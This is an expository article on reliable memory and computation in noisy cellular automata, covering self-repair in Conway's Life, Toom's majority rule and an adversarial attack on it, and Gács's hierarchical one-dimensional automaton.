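One definition of robustness in Life covers more than single cells. A pattern p is robust for a property P within a set C of surroundings if, for every c in C, placing p in c produces a grid that eventually has property P. For example, an eater is robust when C contains only grids with gliders approaching on the right path and P is the property that only the eater remains. A glider placed far away acts as a later attack, so the definition covers some interference during the run. But everything has to be on the grid at the start, and the rule then applies without exception. To cover the one-cell adversary, the definition would also have to quantify over every sequence of flips.

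Robust patterns are hard to find even without this addition. Most work on Life concerns constructions that start on an otherwise empty grid, and much less concerns how they fare in different surroundings. *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) describes automata such as Life as generally vulnerable to noise.

Two of the open problems on LifeWiki's *Problem* page concern indestructibility. In 1972, Conway asked whether there is a bounded pattern whose central cell never changes, whatever lies outside the pattern's boundary. The other problem is to find a bounded pattern that can destroy any single glider, from any direction, and carry on as if nothing had happened. LifeWiki's *Glider destruction* page listed very similar questions as unsolved in September 2023. It also shows that ordinary patterns are far from indestructible. A single well-aimed glider can cleanly destroy any still life of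 up to 11 cells except four, and two gliders are enough for those.

A solution to Conway's problem would not settle the question about flips. His attacker can fill the entire outside of the pattern but must work inwards from there, whereas the one-cell adversary can flip the central cell directly.

Vidunas and Vaicekauskas study a model closer to the question here, in which one random cell flips, the grid settles into a stable or repeating pattern, and then another cell flips. They call a set of non-empty patterns immortal if such flips only ever turn its members into one another. The one-cell adversary can imitate this model by waiting between flips, so any pattern that withstands the adversary indefinitely must belong to an immortal set. Such a set could also store a bit despite widely spaced flips, with the empty grid standing for 0 and any member of the set for 1. They looked for one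 on square grids with opposite edges joined, from 5 × 5 to 10 × 10, by following the patterns that successive flips can produce from a block. They found none, and further flips could still turn every pattern they reached into the empty grid. Larger grids may be different, and whether any non-empty pattern recovers from every possible one-cell flip remains an open problem.

Some patterns in Life can repair themselves to a limited extent. Martin, in *Conway's Game of Life*, reproduces an entry on edge-repair spaceships, moving patterns that can destroy certain objects in their path and then mend the damage to their own edge. David Bell found the first useful ones in 1992. They mend only certain types of damage, so they offer no protection against a flip at an arbitrary place. The fastest spaceships travel at half a cell per tick, so nothing spreading through the empty space behind them can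 catch up, but the adversary can still flip a cell right beside them.

Larger defences remain unfinished. In the Life forum thread *Construction Challenges and Ideas* (LuveelVoom, dvgrn and CARuler, 2025), Jormungant posted a plan for a wall that burns away when a glider hits it. Stable circuitry would then detect the loss, clear the remains and rebuild the wall. Four such walls could form a square that stops any single glider except at the corners. Jormungant had not built the detecting and rebuilding circuitry, which is the difficult part. The circuitry would also need time to work, and a second glider could arrive before the wall was rebuilt.

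Another approach is for self-copying patterns to clear the ground around them and build new copies there, so that the population survives even if individuals do not. *Life inside the game of life*, another forum thread, includes the argument that clearing does not have to be foolproof, because the number of copies still grows on average if clearing fails less than half the time. Dave Greene, who co-wrote a textbook on Life, reported in 2021 that such a mechanism had come to look much more likely, though it certainly would not be foolproof. A success rate above one half is useful against random debris, but much less so against an adversary who can choose the cases in which clearing fails.

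At the opposite extreme, some still patterns provably cannot repair themselves. Ville Salo and Ilkka Törmä discovered a stable patch of cells that can appear at one tick only if it was already there at the tick before, a property that Gan, Li and Zhu (2026) use in *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*. If the adversary flips any cell in the patch, the rule alone will never restore it. A pattern that lasts forever without interference may therefore be unable to recover from it.

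### What a proof of robust gates would have to cover

For a memory, the proof requires two disjoint sets of grids, S₀ and S₁. Any grid in S₀ must still be in S₀ after one tick of the rule followed by any single flip or none, and the same must hold for S₁. For the nine-cell majority memory, the two sets are the configurations with at most four 1s and those with at least five. In Life, the empty grid and the grids with one live cell can serve as S₀, but nobody has found an S₁. A gate requires a chain of sets that leads to the right output, with one set for each combination of inputs and each tick.

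- The sets must allow for a flip at every position, including the repair machinery, the guns that time the signals and the empty space between components.
- Repairs have to succeed while new damage arrives. If a repair takes T ticks, the proof must cover T more flips at places the adversary chooses.
- Damage must stay contained. Debris can send out gliders, which travel until they hit something, so a flip in one gate may wreck another far away.
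- A repaired part must rejoin the circuit in step with the others. A perfect gun that restarts a few ticks late will send its gliders into the wrong collisions.
- The output of one gate has to be good enough as the input of the next, however many gates there are, and someone must be able to read the final answer despite one more flip.

The second is probably the hardest of these to judge by intuition. The adversary has only one flip per tick for the whole grid, however many copies of a component the designer uses. Suppose n copies stand in a square array, d cells apart, and each repair requires gliders to cross the whole array. A glider needs four ticks per cell, so a repair takes at least 4d√n ticks, and the adversary can disable that many copies in that time. A majority of the copies stays intact only if n > 8d√n, which means n > 64d². With d = 1,000, this is 64 million copies, which is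 large but finite, so this count does not rule out a robust construction. The count assumes that each flip ruins only one copy and that the repair gliders get through, and a proof would have to establish both.

Simulating Life on an error-correcting grid would avoid these difficulties, but the flips would then hit the cells of the underlying grid, and that grid's rule, rather than Life's, would make the repairs.

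## Toom's rule: remembering one bit on a two-dimensional grid

In Life, any repairs have to come from patterns of cells, but a designer who is free to choose the rule can build the repairs into it. The best-known rule of this kind bears the name of the mathematician Andrei Toom. Like Life, it runs on a square grid of two-state cells. It only has to remember one bit, which it stores by giving every cell the same value. At each step, every cell takes the majority of three values: its own, its northern neighbour's and its eastern neighbour's. If s(x, y, t) is the value at time t of the cell in column x and row y, with x increasing to the east and y to the north, then

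s(x, y, t+1) = majority of s(x, y, t), s(x+1, y, t) and s(x, y+1, t).

Each cell only has to read its immediate surroundings, however large the grid is. Voting memories in von Neumann's tradition, by contrast, need either connections between all pairs of cells or a well-mixed wiring that links distant cells.

Toom did not invent the rule. According to Swart, Szabó and Toninelli (2022), in *Peierls bounds from Toom contours*, three other Soviet researchers simulated it on a computer in 1969, and Toom heard of their work at a seminar. For some years, researchers thought a cellular automaton might always forget its starting state if noise could push any cell into any state at any step. Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, calls disproving this conjecture Toom's best-known result.

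### How an island of errors shrinks

Suppose the stored bit is 0, and six cells in the shape of a triangle hold the wrong value 1. If no more faults occur, the triangle disappears in three steps:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3
1 0 0      0 0 0      0 0 0      0 0 0
1 1 0      1 0 0      0 0 0      0 0 0
1 1 1      1 1 0      1 0 0      0 0 0
```

The cells on the diagonal edge are corrected first, because the 0s to the north and east of each one outvote it. No new errors appear along the other two edges, because a cell just west of the triangle reads at most one wrong value, from its eastern neighbour, and a cell just south of it reads at most one, from its northern neighbour. The western and southern edges therefore stay in place while the diagonal edge moves inwards by one cell per step.

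Every finite island of errors fits inside a triangle of this shape and disappears no later than the full triangle would. A 10 × 10 square of wrong cells disappears in 19 steps.

Lake and Ro (2025), in *Squeezing codes*, explain why such a rule is hard to find. A cell on the border between 0s and 1s has to act before it could learn which side is the island and which is the surrounding sea. Toom's rule does not need this information. It moves every such diagonal border to the south-west, whichever side holds the 1s, and leaves horizontal and vertical borders in place. If an island has a diagonal edge on its south-western side, that edge moves outwards at first, but only until the island fills the corner of its enclosing triangle. Meanwhile, the north-eastern side keeps advancing and eventually erases the island.

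Lake and Ro also constructed rules that erode islands differently. In one, 0s spread to the north and south on even steps, and 1s spread to the east and west on odd steps. An island of 0s becomes taller and narrower until its width is zero, and an island of 1s becomes wider and flatter until its height is zero.

### Why a symmetric vote is harder to analyse

A majority vote among a cell and all four of its neighbours cannot remove even a small square of errors. In a 2 × 2 block of wrong cells, each cell has two wrong neighbours, so three of the five values in its vote are wrong. The block lasts forever if no more faults occur, and so does a larger square.

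This is fatal if an adversary chooses the values of faulty cells. At a fault rate of 0.1%, the adversary controls all four cells of a given block at the same step with probability 10⁻¹². This takes about 10¹² steps on average, but the block then stays wrong, so eventually every block on the grid is wrong. McCann and Pippenger proved in *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at Low Fault Rates* (2012) that symmetric majority voting fails in this model on every regular grid in the flat plane.

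Nobody knows whether the symmetric rule keeps its bit when faults are random and favour neither value. Swart and colleagues call this a "long-standing open problem", and *Ergodicity of some classes of cellular automata subject to noise* (2017) records the conjecture that the memory survives. As evidence, Gács describes simulations with unbiased noise in which a wrong square with sides of n cells disappears after about n² steps, so its edges retreat at a speed of about 1/n. If the noise favours the wrong value even slightly, it pushes the edges outwards at a constant speed, and a large enough wrong region grows. A proof for unbiased noise would therefore have to use the exact balance between the two kinds of fault, which Toom's method cannot do because it allows faulty cells to take the worst possible values.

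A proof exists for one special kind of noise. If the probability of each new value depends in the right way on how many neighbours hold it, the automaton corresponds to the Ising model, a standard model of magnets, and results about magnets show that the automaton remembers its starting value. Gács calls this version very delicate because the slightest bias toward one value makes it forget.

Toom's rule does not need such a balance, because it erodes islands at a constant speed whatever their size. Noise that favours one value slows the erosion of islands with that value, but sufficiently weak noise does not stop it. According to *Resolution of Toom's rule paradox*, a blog post by the co-author of a 1985 paper on the subject, the rule can therefore keep both values stable over a range of biased noise. In the Ising model, by contrast, even an arbitrarily small magnetic field makes one of the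 two states unstable.

### Toom's theorem

Toom's theorem is about random places and chosen values. All cells of an infinite grid start with the same value a. Faults occur independently at rate ε. In the form that Pippenger and McCann give, the theorem states:

For every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that, at any given time, any given cell is wrong with probability at most δ.

The rate ε depends only on δ, not on how long the memory has to last, so the infinite grid remembers its bit forever. Gács's version of the theorem doesn't require the faults to be independent, only ε-bounded, which means that they coincide no more often than independent faults would.

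In 1980 Toom extended the result to all monotone two-state rules, in which changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. He called a rule an eroder if it removes every finite island of errors when no further faults occur. In his stability theorem, he proved that an eroder withstands faults that all push cells towards the wrong value, provided they are rare enough, and that a monotone rule that is not an eroder fails under such faults at every rate above zero.

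Toom also found a simple geometric test for eroders. It uses the smallest groups of cells that can force the right result by all being right. Each group has a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it, and the rule is an eroder exactly when no point lies in all of these hulls. For Toom's rule, any two of the three cells form such a group. The hulls are the three sides of a triangle, which have no point in common, so the rule is an eroder. In the symmetric vote, any three of the five cells form such a group. Every group either contains the central cell or has two cells on opposite sides of it, so all the hulls contain the centre and the rule is not an eroder.

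Swart and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary rule is an eroder, even on a line of cells. The Game of Life is not monotone, so Toom's theorem does not apply to it.

### Why the adversary's foresight does not help

As noted earlier, an adversary facing a monotone rule can do no better than the greedy strategy of making a cell wrong at every opportunity. This is true even if the adversary knows where every future fault will occur and could follow an enormous number of other strategies, such as leaving a cell alone now to prepare for a cluster of faults later.

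To see why, suppose the right value is 0 and compare two runs with faults at the same places and times. The adversary is greedy in the first run and follows any other strategy in the second. Every cell that is 1 in the second run is then also 1 in the first. This holds at the start, when every cell in both runs is 0. If it holds at some time, then at the next step a cell without a fault reads a 1 in the first run wherever it reads one in the second, so a monotone rule cannot give it a 0 in the first run and a 1 in the second. A cell with a fault is 1 in the first run because the adversary is greedy. The relation therefore holds at every step.

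This turns a problem about an all-knowing opponent into one about a random process in which each fault sets a cell to 1. Majority voting treats 0 and 1 alike, so a proof for a stored 0 also covers a stored 1.

### The idea of the proof

If a cell is wrong at a step when no fault struck it, at least two of the three cells it read were wrong one step earlier. Each of those was either struck by a fault or had itself read at least two wrong cells, and so on. Because every cell was right at the start, every chain of errors traced back this way ends at a fault.

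We must now show that such histories are improbable. By the counting argument for ε-bounded faults, it is enough that the number of possible histories with n faults grows at most exponentially with n.

But the full history may contain far more cells than faults. Suppose 100 faults at one step form a diagonal line. The line of wrong cells then shrinks by one cell per step, so after 99 steps a single wrong cell remains. The full history of that cell contains 5,050 cells but only 100 faults. With so many cells per fault, the number of possible histories would grow too quickly for the argument to work.

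Toom's solution was to select a small part of the history that still includes enough of the faults. Gács, in *A New Version of Toom's Proof*, gives a simplified version in which this part is an "explanation tree". He measures how widely a set of cells is spread by

size = max(−x) + max(−y) + max(x + y),

where each maximum is over all cells in the set. This is the size of the smallest triangle of the eroding shape that contains the set. A single cell has size 0, and any two of the three cells that vote together have size 1.

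Without faults, the rule shrinks such triangles by one unit per step. The history must therefore spread out by at least one unit per step going backwards in time, so a long history has to reach faults that are far apart. The tree connects its n faults with n − 1 links, each of size 1, for a total spread of n − 1. Each unit of spread accounts for at most three connections between consecutive time steps, so the tree has at most 3(n − 1) such connections and at most 4(n − 1) edges in total. The number of trees of this size is at most exponential in n, as the argument requires.

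The method is still in use, and the counting argument in *Local Quantum Fault Tolerance Without Expansion* is modelled on it. *Quantum Memory and Autonomous Computation in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses the rule itself for a different purpose. Each site stores labels for its position within a repeating block and the time in a repeating cycle, and Toom's rule corrects them.

### The proved threshold and the measured one

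Early proofs covered only very small fault rates. Gács's count requires ε to be below about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, although he gives it for a three-dimensional automaton with more connections per cell. Swart and colleagues followed Toom's argument for the two-dimensional rule and derived a bound of 3⁻²¹, or about 10⁻¹⁰.

Swart, Szabó and Toninelli (2025) then raised the lower bound considerably in *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours*. They proved that the critical fault rate, above which no cell stays right in the long run, is at least 1/12,000, or about 0.008%. From simulations, they estimated that the actual rate is about 5.3%, more than 600 times the proved bound. Both figures are for faults that always make a cell wrong, so they apply to the greedy adversary.

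The simulated value comes from measuring how fast the borders between correct and incorrect regions move at different fault rates. Swart and colleagues consider this more reliable than starting with every cell correct and waiting for the memory to fail. Just above the critical rate, a grid can keep its bit for so long that it looks stable.

On a finite grid, random faults will eventually erase the bit, because there is always some chance that they occur nearly everywhere at once. Gács proved a bound for grids whose edges wrap around, so that the eastern neighbour of the last cell in a row is the first cell of that row. If the fault rate is low enough, the probability that the whole grid fails shrinks exponentially with its side length. The bound is useful only for fault rates below about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, but the exponential dependence means a modest increase in size can make the memory last much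 longer.

### Two chosen flips per step

None of these results covers faults chosen by an adversary. Here, the adversary may flip a fixed number of cells after every update of an N × N grid with wrapped edges. Monotonicity still simplifies the problem, because the adversary never gains by correcting a cell and only has to choose which correct cells to flip.

An adversary with one flip per step can never make more than one cell wrong at a time, however long the attack lasts. The wrong cell's north and east neighbours are right, so the next update corrects it. No other cell reads two wrong values, so the error doesn't spread.

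With two flips per step, the adversary can erase the bit. It starts by making two neighbouring cells in one row wrong. At the next update, the rule corrects the eastern cell, but the western cell stays wrong because it and its eastern neighbour were both wrong. The adversary then makes the eastern cell wrong again and flips the next cell to the west, which makes three wrong cells in a row. At every later step, the rule corrects the eastern end, and the adversary flips it back and adds one cell in the west, so the run of wrong cells grows by one cell per step.

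After N − 1 steps, the row reaches all the way around the grid and no longer has an eastern end. Every cell in it has a wrong eastern neighbour, so the row is stable even if the adversary stops.

The adversary can then take over the rest of the grid with one flip per row. Every cell in the row below has a wrong northern neighbour. If the adversary flips one cell there, that cell stays wrong, and at the next update its western neighbour becomes wrong too, because its northern and eastern neighbours are both wrong. The row fills up by one cell per step without further flips. One step after the first of these flips, the adversary can flip the cell directly below, and it can continue down the column in this way until it has flipped one cell in every row.

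The adversary needs 2(N − 1) flips for the first row and one for each of the other N − 1 rows, or 3(N − 1) in total. The whole grid is wrong after 3(N − 1) steps, and the adversary doesn't need to flip any cells during the last third of them. By the time it makes its last flip, N(N + 1)/2 cells are wrong. This is slightly more than half, so even a perfect majority count over the entire grid would give the wrong answer.

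On a grid of a million cells (N = 1,000), the attack takes 2,997 flips over 2,997 steps. Random faults at a rate of 0.1% hit about 1,000 cells per step, or about three million over the same period. Since the simulated threshold is 5.3%, the grid should withstand these random faults for an extremely long time, although proofs of this cover only lower rates. The adversary succeeds with about a thousandth as many faults because it puts them where the rule is weakest.

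The rule is vulnerable because a wrong rectangle of any size loses only one cell at the next update. This is the cell at its north-eastern corner, since every other cell has a wrong neighbour to its north or east. An adversary can preserve the entire rectangle by restoring this corner at every step, although one flip per step is not enough to create a large error. A second flip per step can enlarge the rectangle. If the adversary adds a wrong cell at the western end of the top row, that cell persists and the rule itself makes the cells in the column below it wrong. The attack does not depend on wrapped edges. On an infinite grid, two flips per step create a wrong region that grows without limit, but there the rule would eventually erode it if the adversary stopped.

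This attack does not seem to appear in the literature on Toom's rule, most of which concerns random faults, but anyone can check it by applying the rule by hand. The attack relies on stable strips, which Lake and Ro report. When Toom's rule starts from a random configuration, it sometimes gets stuck with strips of the minority value that span the whole system.

If each of a million cells took the majority value of all the cells at every step, the grid would withstand nearly half a million chosen flips per step. Toom's rule with the same number of cells withstands only one, because each cell reads three cells instead of a million. A larger grid makes the attack take longer but doesn't increase the number of flips it needs per step, which is two for any N.

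### Permanent faults

Because of the same weakness, Toom's rule cannot tolerate permanent faults, even randomly placed ones. Suppose one cell is permanently wrong. If a transient fault makes its western neighbour wrong, that neighbour stays wrong, because its own value and its eastern neighbour's now form a majority. Later transient faults can extend this row of wrong cells westwards, one cell at a time. In the same way, a column of wrong cells can grow southwards from the permanent fault. The rule itself then fills the area between the row and the column, since a cell becomes wrong when its northern and eastern neighbours are wrong.

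The permanent fault holds the north-eastern corner in place, as one of the adversary's two flips does in the attack above, while transient faults make the wrong region grow. However rare permanent faults are, every cell on an infinite grid has some to its north-east, so every cell eventually becomes wrong. If 0.1% of cells are permanently faulty, a 32 × 32 square contains about one of them. If transient faults also occur at a rate of 0.1%, the row and the column each gain a cell about every 1,000 steps, so the wrong region covers an area of that size after tens of thousands of steps.

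In *Memory in Media with Manufacturing Faults*, McCann (2007) proved that neither Toom's rule nor any other monotone two-state automaton on the flat square grid can tolerate permanent and transient faults together, at any rate above zero. The proof does not cover rules that are non-monotone or have more than two states. McCann also showed that a simple three-dimensional version of Toom's rule tolerates both kinds of fault together.

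Pippenger and McCann think this difference between two and three dimensions matters because of an argument by Gács about real hardware. A solid block of components needs power and produces heat in proportion to its volume, but both have to pass through its surface. As the block grows, its volume increases faster than its surface area, so very large machines have to be essentially flat.

McCann and Pippenger found that symmetric voting does better on some hyperbolic grids, where the number of cells grows exponentially with distance. Some of these grids tolerate both permanent and transient faults, and others only transient ones. Grids on which every cell has four neighbours do not tolerate even transient faults, for the same reason as with the 2 × 2 block on the flat grid. If all the cells around one face are wrong, each reads itself and two wrong neighbours.

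### From remembering to computing

A reliable memory for one bit is enough to protect an entire computation. Gács and Reif (1988), in *A simple three-dimensional real-time reliable cellular array*, take any one-dimensional cellular automaton and add two dimensions. Each cell of the original automaton becomes a plane of cells that all hold its state, and the planes stand next to each other in the same order as the original cells. Every step has two parts:

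1. Within each plane, every cell takes the majority of its own value and those of its northern and eastern neighbours.
2. Along each line perpendicular to the planes, every cell applies the original automaton's rule to the results.

If the original automaton simulates a universal Turing machine, the stack can carry out any computation. It takes one step for each step of the original. The encoding is repetition, so reading the result requires no decoding, because any cell in the right plane probably holds the right symbol. Miękisz and Taati (2025), in *Quasicrystalline Gibbs states in 4-dimensional lattice-gas models with finite-range interactions*, state that for every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that, from any starting state of the original automaton, each cell of the stack is wrong at each time with probability at most δ. They used the construction in a mathematical model of quasicrystals,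 solids whose atoms form an ordered pattern that never repeats.

The second part of each step can spread errors from one plane to the next, but it doesn't undo the correction made by the first part. A cell without a fault can be wrong only if the vote went wrong in at least one of the planes it reads, which requires two wrong cells close together in that plane. Suppose that, seen from the front of the stack, the errors in every plane lie within the same triangle. After one step without new faults, they lie within a triangle one unit smaller. If the triangle has ten cells along each edge, the errors may spread up to ten planes further in either direction, but they are all gone after ten steps without new faults.

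This argument does not depend on what the original automaton computes or require its rule to be monotone, because the proof only tracks which cells could be wrong and assumes that any wrong input may produce a wrong output. Life can therefore replace the one-dimensional automaton. Pippenger and McCann describe a four-dimensional grid in which two dimensions run Life and the other two run Toom's rule. Each Life cell becomes a plane of copies that vote among themselves before applying Life's rule. When faults are rare enough, this automaton can simulate any Turing machine with an arbitrarily small probability of error in each cell. The construction does not settle the LessWrong conjecture, because the repairs come from the grid's rule rather than Life's.

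Finite planes are enough for a finite computation. If the original automaton uses S cells for T steps, Gács says each plane's width must be proportional to log(ST), so the number of copies of each symbol is proportional to log²(ST). This result comes from later work by Piotr Berman and Janos Simon, which improved on the original paper.

These guarantees hold only when errors fall in random places. The weakness of repetition schemes that Anshu and colleagues point out is even greater in the stack. Suppose each plane is 100 by 100 cells with wrapped edges, and the automaton only has to store its data. To outvote the right value in one plane in a single step, the adversary would have to flip more than 5,000 of the plane's 10,000 cells, but with the attack described above, it needs at most two flips per step for 297 steps.

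The stack also depends on a common clock that makes all cells update together. Cook, Gács and Winfree (2008), in *Self-stabilizing synchronization in 3 dimensions*, describe the reliable automata then known to work without a common clock as vastly more complex. Gács's objection about power and heat also applies to the stack, because it needs a third dimension. His one-dimensional automaton avoids this objection, but it cannot rely on geometry to remove errors. No monotone two-state rule on a line erodes both islands of 0s and islands of 1s, so the automaton's cells need many more states and a far more complicated rule.

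## Gács's one-dimensional automaton

On a line, an island of errors has only two ends, and their shape does not show which way they should move. Gács therefore used a hierarchy instead of the geometry that Toom's rule relies on. Each group of cells in his automaton acts as one cell of a larger automaton, which repairs the smaller one.

### The positive rates conjecture

The positive rates conjecture concerned infinite lines of cells in which each cell has finitely many states and reads finitely many neighbours, and noise can push any cell into any state at any step. It held that every such automaton is ergodic, meaning that its statistics approach the same long-run distribution from every starting configuration, so it eventually loses all information about its start. The name comes from models without a common clock, in which cells change state at rates that are all positive.

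A finite noisy automaton eventually loses the information it stores, so for real memories the storage time matters. *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (Gács 1986) explains what the conjecture would imply for them. Suppose a ring of K cells stores one bit, and let m_K be the number of steps for which an observer can still recover the bit with an error probability below one third. If the conjecture were true, m_K would stay below a fixed bound however large K became, so beyond a certain point, adding cells to a one-dimensional memory would not make it last longer.

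The informal argument for the conjecture concerns the ends of islands. Suppose every cell stores 0 and noise has produced an island of a million 1s. Around its left end, the cells read

… 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 …

To remove the island, this boundary has to move to the right. But the right end of an island of 0s surrounded by 1s looks the same, and there the boundary has to move to the left. A rule that depends only on nearby bits must treat the two cases alike, so it can't move the boundary the right way in both. If it favours neither direction, noise makes both ends of an island wander at random, and the average time until they meet is infinite, while noise also creates more islands.

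For example, a majority vote among three neighbouring cells corrects a single wrong cell, but two adjacent wrong cells form a majority and persist. At a fault rate p, such pairs appear often enough that the memory loses all resemblance to its starting state after about 1/p² steps. For p = 0.1%, this is a million steps, and a longer line doesn't make the memory last longer.

Other evidence suggested the same conclusion. Lawrence Gray proved in 1987 that every monotone two-state rule on a line loses stored information under such noise if each cell reads only itself and its nearest neighbours. In physics, one-dimensional models of magnets have only one stable state at any temperature above zero. In 1978, Gács, Georgii Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin found a simple, non-monotone rule that removes every finite island if no more faults occur. The rule carries information from one end of an island to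 the other but does not protect it on the way. In his retrospective on Toom's work, Gács credits Kihong Park with showing in 1996 that strongly biased noise defeats the rule.

Gács's automaton satisfies every hypothesis of the conjecture. It runs on a line, its cells have finitely many states and all follow the same local rule, and noise can put any cell into any state. The informal argument also assumes, as the conjecture does not, that a cell at a boundary can use only the stored bits around it. This assumption fails for Gács's automaton, whose cells have many more states, which record each cell's place in an organisation far larger than its neighbourhood. The rule is not monotone, so Gray's theorem does not cover it. The results about magnets do not apply either, because they require a reversible process, meaning one that looks statistically the same when run backwards, and the noisy automaton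 is not reversible.

Boris Tsirelson had already built a one-dimensional memory with a hierarchy of this kind, but its components were of three types, which varied over space and time according to a plan that faults could not alter. Gács kept the cells identical, so he had to store the plan in their states, where faults can destroy it.

### Colonies and work periods

*Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, Gács's longer paper of 2001, starts with a simplified version that withstands only isolated faults. The cells form colonies, which are blocks of Q neighbouring cells. Each cell's state is a string of bits divided into fields. One field holds the cell's address in its colony, from 0 to Q − 1. Another holds its age, which counts the steps of the current U-step work period. Other fields hold stored information, messages in transit and intermediate results.

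The Q cells of a colony together store the state of one cell of a larger automaton, and in each work period they simulate one of its steps. In Gács's smallest example, each cell has 12 bits and a colony has 31 cells. Five of a cell's bits give its address and one holds information. The larger cell also has 12 bits, and each of the colony's first 12 cells stores one of them.

That example has no spare copies. The version that corrects errors stores the larger cell's state three times, and a work period then goes as follows:

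1. The colony takes the majority of its three copies.
2. It sends the result to the colonies on either side and receives theirs.
3. From these three states, it computes the larger cell's next state and writes it into the first third of a holding area.
4. It carries out the first three steps twice more, filling the second and third parts of the holding area.
5. In the last step of the period, all cells copy the holding area into their information fields.

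A single fault can spoil at most one of the three computations or one of the three stored copies, so at most a third of the colony's information is wrong at the end of the period. If the next period is free of faults, the votes correct these errors. A fault may also change a cell's address or age, but the correct value can be worked out from the neighbouring cells.

The 1986 design withstands a small cluster of faults instead of a single fault. It keeps five copies and puts idle steps between the three computations so that one cluster cannot disturb two of them. If damage from the previous period has ruined one copy and a new cluster ruins another, three of the five are still good. Gács notes that three copies would have been enough but that five made the proof a little easier.

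### A larger automaton with the same program

If a large cluster of faults overwrites most of a colony, voting within the colony preserves the wrong value. The colonies on either side still hold the right information, but using it requires coordination over a longer distance. Gács provides this by making the larger automaton run the same program as the smaller one. The larger automaton's cells are the smaller one's colonies, and they form colonies of their own, with addresses, ages and votes.

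A colony of colonies has Q² cells and a work period of U² steps. It simulates one cell of a still larger automaton, and the levels continue without end. With Q = 31, a block has 31 cells at the first level, 961 at the second and 29,791 at the third. *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* (2021) calls this a fixed-point construction and traces its first use to this problem.

A cell does not need unlimited memory to keep track of its position at infinitely many levels, because it stores only its address in its own colony. The colony's address in the next larger block is part of the state of the cell that the colony simulates, and the colony's cells store that state jointly. In one of Gács's examples, cell 55 stores its address in its colony, which is 8. The colony's address in the next larger block is 17, but cell 55 holds at most one bit of that number.

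Corrections pass down through the levels. The cells of every level have a separate field for the bit the automaton has to remember. When a block of colonies votes, the result determines the bit each of its colonies should hold, and each colony writes that bit into its own cells.

This removes the difficulty with islands. The cells at the end of an island of a million 1s still cannot determine locally which way to move the boundary. But with 31 cells per colony, a block at the fifth level has about 28.6 million cells, so the island is a small flaw inside one or two blocks, and a vote at that level overrules it. A larger island requires a vote at a higher level, and an infinite line always has a level high enough.

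The machinery that the 1986 automaton uses to keep one bit is also enough to carry out any computation reliably. The number of cells and the number of steps grow only by a factor that is a power of the logarithm of the computation's size. Gács found it surprising that nobody knew how to remember a bit in one dimension with less machinery. Çapuni and Gács later adapted the hierarchy to a Turing machine.

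### Repairing the organisation

Colonies exist only as patterns in the cells' states, and faults can destroy them as easily as they destroy data. This is the problem Ngo raised, in which the attack also hits the correction machinery. Gács distinguishes four kinds of damage, each with its own remedy. Damage to the stored information is the easiest to repair, because the votes already correct it.

Faults could also alter a program stored in the cells, and the colony would then repeat the mistake in every work period. Gács therefore builds the simulation program into the rule, which faults cannot change, instead of storing it in the cells. The automaton can still run arbitrary computations, because the larger automaton can do them while maintaining itself.

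The next kind of damage leaves visible inconsistencies in the structure. In the 1986 design, two neighbouring cells are consistent if both are alive and they have equal ages and consecutive addresses. Otherwise, there is a break between them. Two procedures, Purge and Heal, run repeatedly during each work period. Their reach depends on a number w, which has to be large. A cluster of faults is at most 3w cells wide, Purge removes groups of up to about w² cells between breaks, and Heal fills gaps of up to about w³ cells. For w = 20, these widths are 60, 400 and 8,000 cells.

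Purge has to remove short groups and keep long ones, although each cell reads only its neighbours. It sends a signal to the right from every break for w² steps. After that, any cell that has received the signal and has a break on its right dies. In a short group, the signal reaches the right-hand end, so the last cell dies. This puts a break next to the cell before it, which dies in turn, and the group disappears from right to left. In a longer group, the signal stops before the last cell, so that cell survives. The other cells survive too, because none of them has a break on its right.

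Heal then revives the dead cells one at a time, starting from the edges of the gap. Each revived cell sets its age and address to agree with its living neighbour. Its stored information is still missing, but the next vote replaces it.

The fourth kind of damage leaves no local sign. Suppose faults erase two neighbouring colonies and put one complete colony in the middle of the gap, half a colony out of line with the others. All cells inside the new colony are consistent with their neighbours, and nothing at its edges shows which colony is misplaced. Gács compares such damage to viruses and cancer, and *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* counts it among the main difficulties of the proof.

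Gács solves this by treating the misplaced colony as legitimate. It goes on simulating a cell of the larger automaton, but a misplaced one with gaps on either side. The larger automaton runs the same kind of program, so it too can kill misplaced cells and fill gaps, and the intruding colony helps carry out its own removal. The larger automata therefore can't be ordinary cellular automata, whose cells have fixed positions. Gács had to define a more general class, in which cells can appear, disappear and stand at irregular distances, and much of the proof's length comes from showing that the rules work in all these situations.

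### Sorting faults into bursts

Each level can repair only damage up to a certain size, so the proof has to show that larger damage is rare enough for the levels above to handle. In a simplified calculation, a colony of Q cells with a work period of U steps has QU points in space and time at which a fault could occur, each with probability ε. The colony's simulated step goes wrong only if at least two faults occur in roughly this area, which has a probability of about (QUε)². With Q = 100, U = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻¹², that probability is about 10⁻¹⁴.

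| Level | Failures per cell and step at that level |
|---|---|
| Actual cells | 10⁻¹² |
| Colonies | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Colonies of colonies | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Next level | 10⁻²⁶ |
| Level after that | 10⁻⁴² |

The failure rate at each level is 10¹⁰ times the square of the rate at the level below, so the rates fall from level to level, as the scheme requires, only if ε is below 10⁻¹⁰. They then fall so fast that their sum over all levels is small. The area of space and time that one simulated step covers grows by a factor of only 100,000 per level.

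The actual proof does this by sorting the faults. Let P be the width of a colony and T the length of its work period in the 1986 design. A set of faults is 0-sparse if it is empty. It is 1-sparse if, in every area of wP cells by wT steps, all the faults fit into a single box of 3w cells by 3w steps. It is k-sparse if, in every area of wPᵏ cells by wTᵏ steps, one can delete the faults in a single box of 3wPᵏ⁻¹ cells by 3wTᵏ⁻¹ steps and leave a (k − 1)-sparse set.

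A 1-sparse set thus consists of small bursts that are far apart. In a 2-sparse set, several small bursts may come close together, but only inside a box that is isolated on a larger scale. The first level repairs the small bursts. Whatever happens in such a box amounts to one small burst among the cells of the second level, which repairs it.

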